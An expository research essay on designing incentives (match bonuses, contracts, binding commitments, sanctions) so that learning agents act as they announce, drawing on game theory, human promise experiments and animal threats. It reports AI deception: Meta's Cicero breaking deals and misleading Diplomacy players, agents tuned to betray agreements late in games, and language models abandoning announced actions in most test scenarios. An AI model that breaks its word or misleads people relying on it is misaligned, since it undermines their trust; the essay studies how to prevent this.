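In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let two simple learning programs play the game up to 10 million times. Each program's only record of earlier rounds is its estimates of how much each choice tends to earn, so it cannot retaliate against a particular partner. This is meant to resemble learning in a large population of strangers. The number could take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Both programs experimented often at first, then gradually less until they had almost stopped.

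Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. The two programs settled close to an equilibrium in nearly all of them. The sender conveyed less information as the bias increased. With a bias between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, the sender can convey nothing in equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan also cite an earlier study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, in which neural networks learned to communicate in a similar game despite a bias.

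In one variant, where low numbers were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring every message and always choosing the same action, while the sender earned more. This fits poorly with the view that a listener can always protect itself. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but they suspect the result has to do with cases where several actions are equally good for the receiver.

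Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reached a different result with a similar learning sender. In every round, their receiver knows the sender's current strategy and chooses its best response, rather than learning by trial and error. It is like a person who works out an algorithm's strategy faster than the algorithm changes it.

When both players want the same thing, they stop babbling in this setup without any extra reward. The receiver can choose any number, so even a faint pattern in the messages shifts its choice slightly towards the right answer. That raises the sender's reward and strengthens the pattern. In Eccles and colleagues' account of babbling, by contrast, a listener with one clearly best action ignores a faint pattern. With 21 possible numbers, Calvano and colleagues prove that any habit the sender settles on must achieve at least 98% of the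 possible gain from communication. None of their main simulations reached 100%, because the sender experiments a lot at first. The receiver therefore doesn't fully trust its messages, and the sender learns to exaggerate in response. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always ended up revealing the number exactly.

They prove that with a large enough bias, the sender never settles on any of the game's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, senders with high numbers all used the same messages, and those with lower numbers kept changing theirs. A sender whose number is 0.3 wants the receiver to choose a higher one, so it learns to use the message that a sender with 0.35 has been using. The receiver then responds to that message with a lower number, and the sender moves on to the next message. Eventually almost no senders use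 the lowest message. The receiver then treats it as uninformative and responds with 0.5, which attracts senders with numbers near the middle, and the cycle continues.

Both players earned more on average from this shifting code than they would in the best equilibrium. Messages in the cycle inform only a receiver who keeps up with the code, and they would mislead one who relied on its earlier meanings.

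The two studies differ in more than one way, and no single difference has been shown to explain why their results differ. The receiver in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations has to learn the sender's habits from experience, at the same rate as the sender learns. Their programs also stop experimenting, while Calvano and colleagues' sender always keeps experimenting a little. Longer experimentation brought Condorelli and Furlan's programs closer to the most informative equilibrium, but it lowered the sender's payoff in Calvano and colleagues' cycles.

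Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver lagged behind, the sender would be adjusting to habits the receiver had already given up, and the sender's messages might become more extreme until communication broke down. They also conjecture that a patient receiver could impose the code it prefers by punishing the sender for using any other, provided that the sender takes future rewards into account. This is the same strategy as the hiring manager's refusals.

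### Changing the size of the incentive

A direct test of the match bonus would reward speakers in a mixed-motive game when their actions match their messages, set the bonus below and then above the gain from lying, and let the listeners keep learning. None of the experiments above does this, but some vary a related incentive.

Jaques and colleagues tried different weights for the influence reward when training the agents' messages. The weights that earned the group the most reward were 2.752 in Cleanup and 4.825 in Harvest, but these may not have been the weights that made the messages most truthful.

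Lin and colleagues come closer by adding to the obedience constraint a condition that the receiver must gain at least a margin, ε, from responding to the messages as it does. In a simplified version, if the hiring manager must gain at least 3 from following the letters about 30 students, the professor can recommend at most 7 of the 20 weak ones, instead of 10. In the experiments, the professor became more honest as either ε or the penalty for violating the constraint increased.

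Lin and colleagues measure honesty as the absolute difference between how often the professor sends a given signal for strong students and how often she sends it for weak ones. The score is 1 if she recommends only strong students, 0.5 if she also recommends half the weak ones, and 0 if her letters are uninformative. But it is also 1 if she recommends only weak students. The professor used opposite codes in different training runs, and the manager learned to read each one. By the definitions used here, the score therefore measures how informative the letters are, and a larger margin made them more informative.

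This incentive also differs from a correlation reward in what it rewards. The professor describes a fact and takes no later action, so she has no promise to keep. The constraint penalises her when the manager would have done better by responding differently, so the designer must estimate the manager's rewards during training. A match bonus only requires the designer to compare the speaker's message with its action.

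Calvano and colleagues tried something more like a match bonus in their version of Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave every message a natural meaning, so that the message "0.3" stands for the number 0.3. They then considered either a small penalty for a sender who departs from that meaning or a share of receivers who take every message literally. In both cases the sender tended to adopt the natural meanings instead of an arbitrary code, but its behaviour otherwise followed the same patterns as before. A small penalty can therefore be enough to make a sender use one code rather than its opposite when it has no other reason to prefer either, but it takes a larger penalty to stop a sender from exaggerating when it benefits from doing so.

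## Binding the action to the message instead of paying for a match

An agent can still break its word if it is willing to forfeit the match bonus κ. Other designs let agents sign contracts that attach payments to particular acts, or have the environment carry out what the agents announced. If nobody enforces promises, agents can punish others for breaking them. A designer can also build an agent that writes its messages from its own plans, as Meta did for the board game Diplomacy.

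### Contracts that agents sign

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) lets learning agents sign a contract before they play. A contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents when someone takes a particular action in a particular situation. One agent proposes a contract, and the agents then accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, they play the game with the transfers added; otherwise, they play the original game. The contract can also include a payment on signing.

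Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, so a lone defector and its victim now get −1.5 each. Cooperating is then better for each agent whatever the other does. Both agents accept the contract, because they get −1 with it and −2 without it.

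In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earned 3 and a lone defector earned 5, two players with a match bonus above 2 both announced that they would defect, and did so. Under a contract that made a defector pay a cooperator more than 2, both would cooperate. The bonus rewards any action that matches the announcement, including defection, whereas the contract penalises defection itself and compensates the player who cooperated.

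Agents that sign a contract can still take any action. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that a contract can't be "broken" in their system, because an agent that defects and pays has complied with it. If the payment in their example were 0.5 instead of 1.5, both agents would sign and then defect, so a contract can fail because the payment is too small, just as a bonus can.

They prove that contracts can always solve the problem in principle, if the agents observe the full state of the game and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game) then gives the group the highest possible total reward. The proof uses a contract that fines an agent for any departure from the best joint plan. The fine is as much as the agent could earn in the whole game.

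The total may be divided very unequally. The agent that proposes the contract can set the signing payment so that the others do no better than without a contract. In the example, it could charge the other agent 1 for signing, leaving itself with 0 and the other agent with −2. The result can also fail if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent may then behave badly at first to strengthen its bargaining position.

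The experiments covered five games, each with two, four or eight agents. They were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which agents invest in a shared fund, the Cleanup and Harvest games that Jaques and colleagues used, and a game in which an ambulance is stuck behind cars approaching a merge. The ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. The researchers decided what each contract would pay for, and the agents chose only the amount. In Cleanup, for example, the other agents paid up to 0.2 for each piece of waste that an agent removed. In Harvest, an agent paid up to 10 for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

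Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives: training each agent separately, letting agents reward each other without an agreement, and training one central controller to run all the agents for the highest total reward. Standard training with contracts worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents, so the researchers split training into two phases. Agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

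With this method, groups using contracts earned at least as much as the central controller in nearly every version of Cleanup, Harvest and the ambulance game. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had so much space that they hardly competed, and separate training did best. In the public goods game, the central controller did better than the two-phase method, especially with more agents. Each result is an average over five runs.

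### Agents that choose whether to commit

Contracts of this kind require somebody to transfer reward between agents, which may not be possible outside a simulation. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, developed a method without payments, called differentiable commitment learning. Each step of the game has three stages:

1. Each agent announces an action that it proposes to take.
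2. Each agent sees all the proposals and either commits to the joint plan or declines.
3. If all the agents commit, the environment carries out their proposals. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

An agent can safely propose to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma under these rules, because the proposal binds it only if both agents commit, and it can decline to commit if the other agent proposes to defect. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one. Their training method helps agents find the better outcome by letting each one calculate how changing its proposal would affect the others' decisions to commit. An optional penalty also discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

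The announcements are truthful whenever everyone commits, because the environment binds the agents to them. When someone declines, an agent that proposed to cooperate may well defect, since it then chooses its action without considering the proposals. This misleads nobody, because all the agents know that the plan has failed. A match bonus would still count it as a mismatch, so a designer who added one should give it only for proposals that everyone accepted.

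In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the contract example, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents trained separately learned to defect. A mediator that recommended actions to maximise the total reward came second, but it did worse when the researchers required its recommendations to suit each agent's interests.

Agents using the contract method of Christoffersen and colleagues also ended up defecting, although the method succeeded in the original study. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues ran the released code and attribute the failure to the lack of hand-written rules about which contracts the agents could propose. They also used smaller networks, with 8 units per layer instead of 64. If their explanation is right, the original success depended on the designer knowing in advance which act to penalise.

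A binding promise without payment has a different limitation, because an agent will only accept a plan that benefits it. As Christoffersen and colleagues point out, no agent in Cleanup would agree to clean the river while the others collected the apples. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues tested a similar problem in a game where one agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no single-step plan benefited both. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step. A match bonus that covers only the next action gives agents no reason to keep to such a schedule.

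Agents can also all keep an agreement that lets some of them contribute less. In a public goods game with two, three, five or ten agents, they accepted the joint plan in more than 99% of cases. If each contribution grows by half and everyone shares the proceeds equally, the highest possible total gain is 2.5 for five agents and 5 for ten. The actual totals were 1.99 and 3.66, about what four contributors out of five and seven out of ten would produce. With seven contributors out of ten, each contributor still gains 0.05, so it has a reason to accept a plan that lets the other three contribute nothing.

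### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no such enforcement. Seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously. Players need one another's support to make progress, but the rules don't bind them to their agreements.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied the game with artificial agents that negotiated in a fixed format instead of ordinary language. In one version, two agents could agree on peace, which meant staying out of each other's territory for a turn. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves that both would make. When agreements were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. Agents that could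 agree on peace won up to 56% more often.

The researchers then let some agents break agreements. One type, the conditional deviator, signed an agreement, assumed that its partner would keep it, and chose its own best move. These agents won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Other agents could see the broken agreement once the moves were public. Some then refused to negotiate with the deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called sanctioning agents, chose the move that maximized their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move gives a sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 18% and 20%. The agent chooses the second move, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the deviator's by ten. When most players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than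 the sanctioning agents did.

Kramár and colleagues next built a deviator that kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was above one threshold and the other agents' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds so that the deviator won as often as possible against six sanctioning agents.

The best version kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. In games where it broke an agreement, it first did so on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace agreements and turn 93 of 110 with exact moves. It won about 53% of those games, whereas seven equally strong players would each win about 14%. Breaking agreements may not have caused all those wins, because the agent waited until its opponents were weak. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with peace agreements, and 1.0% more often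 with exact moves.

The sanctions therefore worked as long as the victims could retaliate. A fixed match bonus has a similar weakness, because an agent may gain far more by lying on the last turn than on the first.

The tuned deviator could adjust only its two thresholds, because the researchers did not further train its networks. They had also programmed the other agents to retaliate. Retaliation reduces an agent's own chance of winning, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents could keep learning, they might stop punishing deviators or start breaking agreements themselves.

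### Cicero: messages written from a plan

Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy against people in ordinary English, combined a language model with a separate planning program. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the planner chose Cicero's intended moves each turn and the moves to seek from the other player. The language model then wrote a message to fit those moves.

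Cicero's language model learned from more than 40,000 human games, in which players often lied. To teach it how messages relate to plans, the researchers had to label each human message with the moves it expressed. They couldn't use the moves the player later made, because the player might have lied or changed plans. Instead, they trained another model on exchanges that an automatic lie detector classified as truthful, and used it to infer what each message implied. A false promise not to attack should therefore be labeled "no attack", so the language model learned to write as though players meant what they said.

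This worked most of the time. In 126 test situations, experts judged 92.9% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83.3% for a version that was given the state of the board but not the plan. Filters then removed some of the messages that didn't fit the plan, made no sense or were strategically poor.

In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta AI presented Cicero's honesty as a strength, and Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reported that the designers had decided to make it totally honest. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quoted a more limited claim by Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, who wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind.

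*AI Deception* (2023) disputes the claim that Cicero was honest, arguing that it planned deceptions, broke deals and told outright lies. The paper also argues that an honest agent must both make commitments sincerely and later act on them. In one example, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. In another, it promised an alliance and later attacked Russia. These examples show that Cicero misled people, but a few selected exchanges can't show how often.

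Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. A program extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the players' actual moves. It found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.5% of people's messages to one another, and 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. These are shares of all messages, not of all promises, so they can't be compared with the 99.8% of agreements that the tuned deviator kept.

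The program was also unreliable. Only about half of the messages it flagged were broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance, because it only looked for specific moves. The human players had the opposite impression of who was more honest, and judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. However, they were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages between people.

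Cicero's victories are also weak evidence that honesty helps an agent win. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another, the most useful form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero seems to have won mainly through its tactics, so it may have had little to gain from lying.

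### When the plan changes after the message

Part of the dispute comes from how Cicero planned. It recalculated its plan each time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. Suppose Cicero is playing France and tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel, which is its plan at the time. Germany then offers to support an attack. Cicero recalculates and attacks through the Channel, so its message to England was sincere but turned out to be false.

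Cicero could have sent England a new message based on the new plan, but this would have revealed the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues recognised that messages written from true plans could leak information to an opponent, and they used the filters to reduce this risk. Cicero could therefore leave England relying on a promise that no longer matched Cicero's plan. For this reason, Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even if the player did not intend to deceive.

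Lewis's claim is about sincerity, while these critics also require truthfulness, so both sides can agree about what happened in this example and still disagree about whether Cicero was honest. But the accusation that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep is also about sincerity. To test it, researchers would have to compare each message with Cicero's plan when it sent the message, because they can't tell a lie from a change of plan using only the messages and moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's plans, but used them to measure persuasion.

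Cicero's design still allowed insincere messages. About 7% of the messages in the expert test didn't fit the plan, and the filters may not have caught all of them. Messages could also refer to later turns, which Cicero didn't plan strategically. For those turns, it used a model that predicted what a human player would do, so a promise about next year's moves didn't reflect a decision by the planner.

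Even sincere messages can be of little use if plans change often. Suppose the driver at the junction plans to stop on half her trips and always shows her plan on the sign, but does the opposite on 30% of trips, whatever her plan was. Her sign matches what she does 70% of the time, but her speaker consistency is only 0.12 bits, compared with one bit if she never changed her mind.

A match bonus would penalise these changes. To let her change her mind, a designer could award κ if her latest sign matches her action. But she could then show "stop" until the other driver pulled out, switch to "go" at the last moment, and still receive the bonus. To prevent this, the designer would need to set a deadline for corrections that leaves the other driver enough time to respond.

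### Who checks, who pays and who can refuse

| Design | Who checks the act? | Who pays for a broken promise? | Can an agent decline to promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match bonus | The designer's reward program | The speaker, who forfeits κ | Only if the rules allow a blank or vague message |
| Formal contract | The environment, which transfers the reward | An agent that takes a penalised action pays the others | Yes, any agent can veto the contract |
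| Voluntary commitment | The environment, which carries out the plan | Nobody, because agents cannot break an accepted plan | Yes, and then no agent is bound |
| Sanctions in Diplomacy | The other party to the agreement | The deviator, but punishing it also costs the punisher | Yes |
| Cicero | Only the other players, after the moves | The player who relied on the promise, unless others retaliate | Yes, it can stay silent |

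A match bonus requires much of the same information as a contract, because the designer has to observe the act and know what the agent agreed to do. If the designer can get this information while the agents are in use, a contract, unlike a bonus, compensates the victim, and a binding commitment prevents the breach altogether. A bonus is more useful if the designer can check actions only during training. The agents might keep their promises out of habit after the bonus ends, but if they continue to learn from their ordinary rewards, they can learn to break their promises.

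The right to refuse protects agents from bad agreements. The commitment agents used it to reject plans in which they would cooperate and the other agent would defect. Refusals in that system are also public, so nobody keeps relying on a rejected plan. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a player can stop writing before it attacks, and its neighbour has to guess whether the last promise still holds.

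## Human promises and animal threats

People often keep promises that nobody enforces, and some animals attack after making threats that take almost no effort. No designer rewards them for matching their actions to their signals, but people may feel bad about breaking their word, and animals that bluff may get hurt. Experiments on people and animals show how such deterrents work and how much lying remains despite them.

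### Promises in a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play a game once, for money, with a stranger. The first player can end the game, which gives both players $5, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either take $14 and leave the first player nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. The roll gives the first player $12 unless the die shows a one, which gives him nothing. A first player who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether the second player broke a promise or rolled a one.

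In some sessions, the second player could first write the first player a note saying anything. A self-interested second player would always promise to roll and then, if trusted, take the money, because taking it paid $4 more than rolling. In another version of the game, the first player could end it with $7 each, which made trusting less attractive.

| | No messages | Messages from the second player |
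|---|---|---|
| $5 version: first player trusted | 56% | 74% |
| $5 version: second player rolled | 44% | 67% |
| $7 version: first player trusted | 23% | 47% |
| $7 version: second player rolled | 25% | 49% |

Of the 91 second players who could write a note, 48 promised to roll, and 38 of them (79%) did. Of the other 43, 14 (33%) rolled. Part of this gap may exist because people who already meant to roll were more likely to promise. But that can't explain why second players as a group rolled 57% of the time when they could write, compared with 34% without messages. Notes from the first player to the second, which could contain requests but no promise to roll, brought no improvement.

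The promises were informative. A first player who trusted one could expect to earn about $7.90, more than he would get by ending either version of the game. But some students broke their promises, including one who wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" and then took the money. Nobody recorded what these students intended as they wrote, so the broken promises may include changes of mind as well as lies.

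### Guilt, or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the kept promises by guilt aversion, a dislike of disappointing what other people expect. Let τ be the probability of a roll that the second player thinks the first player has in mind. A roll is worth $10 to the first player on average, so the second player thinks he expects 10τ dollars. Taking the money disappoints him by that amount and costs the second player γ × 10τ in guilt, where γ is her sensitivity to guilt. She rolls if

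14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4

If γ is 0.6 and she thinks he sees a 50% chance that she will roll, her guilt from taking the money would be equivalent to losing $3, so she takes it. If she thinks her promise has raised his estimate to 80%, the guilt would be equivalent to losing $4.80, so she rolls.

The guilt from lying therefore grows with the listener's trust, unlike a fixed match bonus κ. But guilt aversion does not deter lying where nobody expects the truth, as in Charness and Dufwenberg's example of poker, in which players bluff without remorse.

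After the players had chosen, the researchers paid them for accurate guesses about one another's expectations. In every version of the game, second players who rolled thought first players had higher expectations of them than those who took the money did. In the $5 version with notes, those who rolled guessed that first players' average estimate of the chance of a roll was 73%, while those who took the money guessed 45%. This fits guilt aversion, but Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they can't rule out the reverse, that people who had decided to roll simply assumed others expected it.

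People might also dislike breaking their word regardless of what anyone expects. This dislike would work like a fixed match bonus, or like the simplest lying costs in economic models. The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise normally raises the listener's expectations while committing the speaker. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated them by switching participants' partners after the participants had talked.

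In his experiment, 192 students in Germany played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. Two students chatted by computer, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to decide between the same options as before, in euros. In half the pairs, it also gave the decider a new partner from another pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the messages her new partner had received from his original partner. The new partner didn't know whether a switch had happened, so he had the same reason to expect a roll as before.

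The table shows what deciders did after promising to roll. The middle column is their estimate of how strongly their partner expected a roll, from 0 to 1.

| The decider's partner | Estimated expectation | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person she had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner who had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

The first two groups of partners expected a roll about equally (0.80 and 0.76, not a statistically significant difference), but deciders rolled far more often for the person they had promised. Between the second and third rows, expectations fell but behaviour hardly changed. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping promises as such. The commitment also seems to be to a particular person, because deciders who had promised one partner were no more generous to another.

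That conclusion may not hold for every kind of promise. When other researchers used partner switching in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only one player sends a message, the pattern reversed. Second players who had promised rolled 74% of the time for the person they had promised and 70% for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, which is not a significant difference. They rolled 59% of the time for a new partner who had received no promise. Expectations mattered there, apparently regardless of who had made the promise. One possible reason for the different results is that Vanberg's students promised each other the same thing in a conversation, which is closer to an agreement than a one-way promise is.

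Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, changed the recipient's expectations while leaving the decider's promise in place. After the decider sent her message, both players learned whether she had a five-in-six or a one-in-six chance of being able to pay the recipient anything. Only the decider then found out whether she could pay. Deciders who could pay therefore faced recipients with either high or low expectations. Those who had promised gave $7.08 out of a possible $12 when expectations were high and $6.48 when they were low. Among those who had made no promise, the difference was not significant.

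They propose that people respond to others' expectations only if their own promise supports those expectations. This would reconcile their result with Vanberg's, but not with the one-way experiment, in which someone else's promise made a difference. The proposal also rests partly on comparing people who chose to promise with people who chose not to, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The $0.60 effect is small, and they estimate that just under half of the participants felt no guilt of this kind.

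Sengupta and Vanberg (2023), in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, found evidence that people deciding whether to keep a promise also consider how much worse off the listener would be for having relied on it if it were broken, apparently because they don't want to cause regret. Motives may also differ between people. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, report that men in their experiment were more guilt-averse than women, while moral commitment drove more of the women's choices.

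### When nobody can tell who broke the promise

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the trust game under a double-blind procedure, which removed concern about what an outside observer might think. People who keep promises only to look good would have no reason to keep them when a breach is hidden, but the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. The first players in the original game already couldn't be sure who had broken a promise, so the repeat mainly shows that the students weren't keeping promises just to look good to the experimenters.

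*Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) tested what happens when players can deny to each other that they broke a promise. Pairs of students could promise to split money evenly, £6 each, instead of taking £10 and leaving the other with nothing. Each student had to finish a counting task before choosing, and if the computer cut them off first, it chose for them at random. In one condition, the students had so much time that a selfish outcome was almost certainly deliberate. In the other, the computer could cut them off at any moment, so a selfish player could blame the computer. The students learned about the time limit only after exchanging promises.

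Among students who had exchanged promises and finished the task, 24% broke their promise when they had no excuse and 51% did so when they had one. Some students evidently kept their promises to avoid being seen as promise-breakers. But about half kept their word even when they had an excuse, while only about a fifth of students who couldn't communicate chose the even split. The study also checked whether students worked slowly so that the computer would make the selfish choice for them, and found none of the expected slowing.

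Promises can matter outside the laboratory too. In the first experiment of *Promises on the go* (2023), researchers gave students at a German cafeteria €4. Of those who promised to pay back at least half, 63% did, although they faced no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise. In a control group that simply decided whether to return money, 22% paid some back.

The wording may also matter. In Charness's earlier prisoner's dilemma, senders kept only about one promise in ten. Ederer and Stremitzer note that prewritten promises had only small effects in a later trust experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, unlike the free-form notes of 2006. But the promises in the deniability study were prewritten too, and they clearly worked. No one has yet explained which features of a message make people feel bound by it.

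### Why a threat might mean nothing

In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and other biologists who applied game theory to animal fights expected threats to carry little information about whether an animal would attack. If threats take no effort, carry no risk and make rivals retreat, animals that are unwilling to fight gain by threatening too. Natural selection should then make the display as uninformative as the sign of the driver who always shows "go". Signals of size can stay informative because a small animal may be physically unable to fake them, but any animal can signal an intention it doesn't have.

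Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki (2006), in *Bird Song as a Signal of Aggressive Intent*, tested this with male song sparrows. They played recorded song on each male's territory to provoke him, recorded his response, and then presented a stuffed sparrow that he could attack. They compared the earlier displays of males that attacked with those of males that didn't. The reliable predictor of attack was soft song, which is so quiet that only a nearby bird can hear it. More conspicuous behaviour, such as answering the recording with the same type of song, did not reliably predict attack.

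The result contradicts the strong claim that threats reveal nothing, but it also shows that most of the displays an observer would notice predicted attack poorly. However, Akçay and colleagues (2013) later found, in *Song Type Matching Is an Honest Early Threat Signal in a Hierarchical Animal Communication System*, that matching an intruder's song did predict attack when they measured it early in the encounter.

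A stuffed bird is useful for testing whether an animal follows through on its threats, because it doesn't leave. A live rival leaves when a threat works, so nobody sees whether the threatening animal would have attacked.

### Retaliation and the bluffs that survive it

Retaliation might explain why soft song is reliable. The effort of singing can't, because singing quietly takes no special strength. Enquist (1985), in *Communication During Aggressive Interactions*, modelled contests in which a weak animal can display as if it were strong. The display takes no effort, but it may bring on a fight with an opponent that really is strong. If such a fight is dangerous enough, weak animals do better by signalling that they are weak. Consistent with this, Anderson, Searcy and colleagues (2012), in *The Receiver-Dependent Cost of Soft Song*, found that male song sparrows reacted more aggressively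 to soft song than to loud song.

A simple example shows how much retaliation can deter bluffing. Half of the birds that hold territories are willing to fight for them, and half are not. The willing ones always threaten. An unwilling bird that bluffs gains 4 if the intruder leaves, but loses 12 if the intruder stays and attacks. If it doesn't threaten, it gives up the territory and gets 0. An unwilling bird therefore does better by bluffing only if intruders attack after fewer than a quarter of threats.

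If more than a quarter of intruders are strong enough to fight regardless of the threat, no unwilling bird bluffs, and every threat is sincere. This is a simple version of Enquist's mechanism. But suppose intruders challenge a threat only when they expect to gain by it. An intruder gains 4 by challenging a bluffer, loses 1 by challenging a sincere bird, and gets 0 by leaving. If there were no bluffs, intruders would always lose by challenging, so they would stop, and unwilling birds would again gain by bluffing.

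In equilibrium, one threat in five is a bluff, because an intruder's expected gain from challenging is then 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. Intruders challenge a quarter of threats, which makes unwilling birds indifferent between bluffing and giving up. A quarter of the unwilling birds bluff. Threats are therefore mostly reliable, but intruders keep challenging some of them because some are bluffs.

Harsher retaliation doesn't reduce the share of bluffs in this example. If a challenged bluffer loses 36 instead of 12, intruders need to challenge only a tenth of threats to limit bluffing, and one threat in five is still false. Making challenges safer does reduce the share of bluffs, to one threat in nine if an intruder loses 0.5 instead of 1 when it challenges a sincere bird.

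Bluffing can also survive because some animals have little to lose. Mantis shrimps that have just shed their hard outer covering are too soft to fight, but may still threaten intruders. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (1995), in *The Cost of Threat Displays and the Stability of Deceptive Communication*, showed that in a stable population the strongest and the weakest animals can both threaten while those in between do not. These bluffs concern the animal's ability to fight more than its intentions, but they still mislead a rival that backs down.

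### What carries over to trained agents

A designer could add a fine for bluffing to the bird example. If the fine applies only when an intruder stays and the bluffer backs down, it works just like harsher retaliation. Intruders challenge less often, but one threat in five is still a bluff, however large the fine. If the fine applies to every bluff, including those that succeed, a fine of 2 still leaves that share unchanged, but a fine above 4 stops bluffing altogether because it exceeds what the bird gains from even an unchallenged bluff. Unlike retaliation, a designer's fine can therefore penalise a lie that the listener believed.

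To do so, the designer has to recognise a successful bluff. A match bonus that compares only the message and the act would count a sincere threat as false whenever the rival retreated and no attack followed. An agent trained on it might learn to avoid effective threats, or to attack rivals that were already leaving. In a simulation, the designer could rerun the encounter with a rival that stays, just as the field experiment used a stuffed sparrow that couldn't retreat. Promises are easier to score if the promised act doesn't depend on what the listener does, but "I'll roll if you trust me" raises the same problem when the listener declines.

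The human results carry over less directly. People come to the experiment with guilt and a dislike of breaking their word, whereas an agent trained from scratch on its own reward has neither unless the designer adds something equivalent. The match bonus imitates the dislike of breaking one's word. A designer can give every agent the same bonus, while many of the students had too little of this dislike to resist a gain of a few dollars. To imitate guilt, the penalty would have to depend on how much the listener relied on the message. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a listener who always defects on hearing "defect", a fine slightly above 4 times the probability that he believes a promise to cooperate would be enough at every level of trust. To calculate this fine, the designer needs access to the listener's policy, which they may have during training but are unlikely to have afterwards.

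Listeners who benefit from challenging suspicious messages don't need a designer to keep rewarding honesty. An intruding bird challenges a threat because it may win a territory, and it will keep doing so as long as that is true. The sanctioning agents in Diplomacy, by contrast, punished agents that broke agreements only because the researchers had programmed them to. If challenging a suspected liar benefits the listener, agents can learn to do it from their ordinary rewards, but the bird example suggests that they will then tolerate some lying.

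## Whether language-model agents do what they announce

Agents trained from scratch start with symbols that mean nothing, but language models learn from text by people who make promises and often keep them. Several studies from 2026 tested whether agents built on these models keep their word when nobody enforces it. The studies didn't use a correlation reward, but they show what behaviour such a reward would have to change and which failures it would not detect.

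### Announcements the models didn't choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games. A prompt gave the model the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and a summary of what two to four other players had announced. The model then chose its real action. The other players existed only in the prompt. For every distinct combination of announcements, the researchers asked each model five times and counted the most common answer as its decision. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

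The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. The test therefore can't measure sincerity, because the model intended nothing when it "announced" its action. The researchers argue that a model that abandons an assigned announcement would probably abandon its own too. This is uncertain, since students in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises more often than they honoured someone else's.

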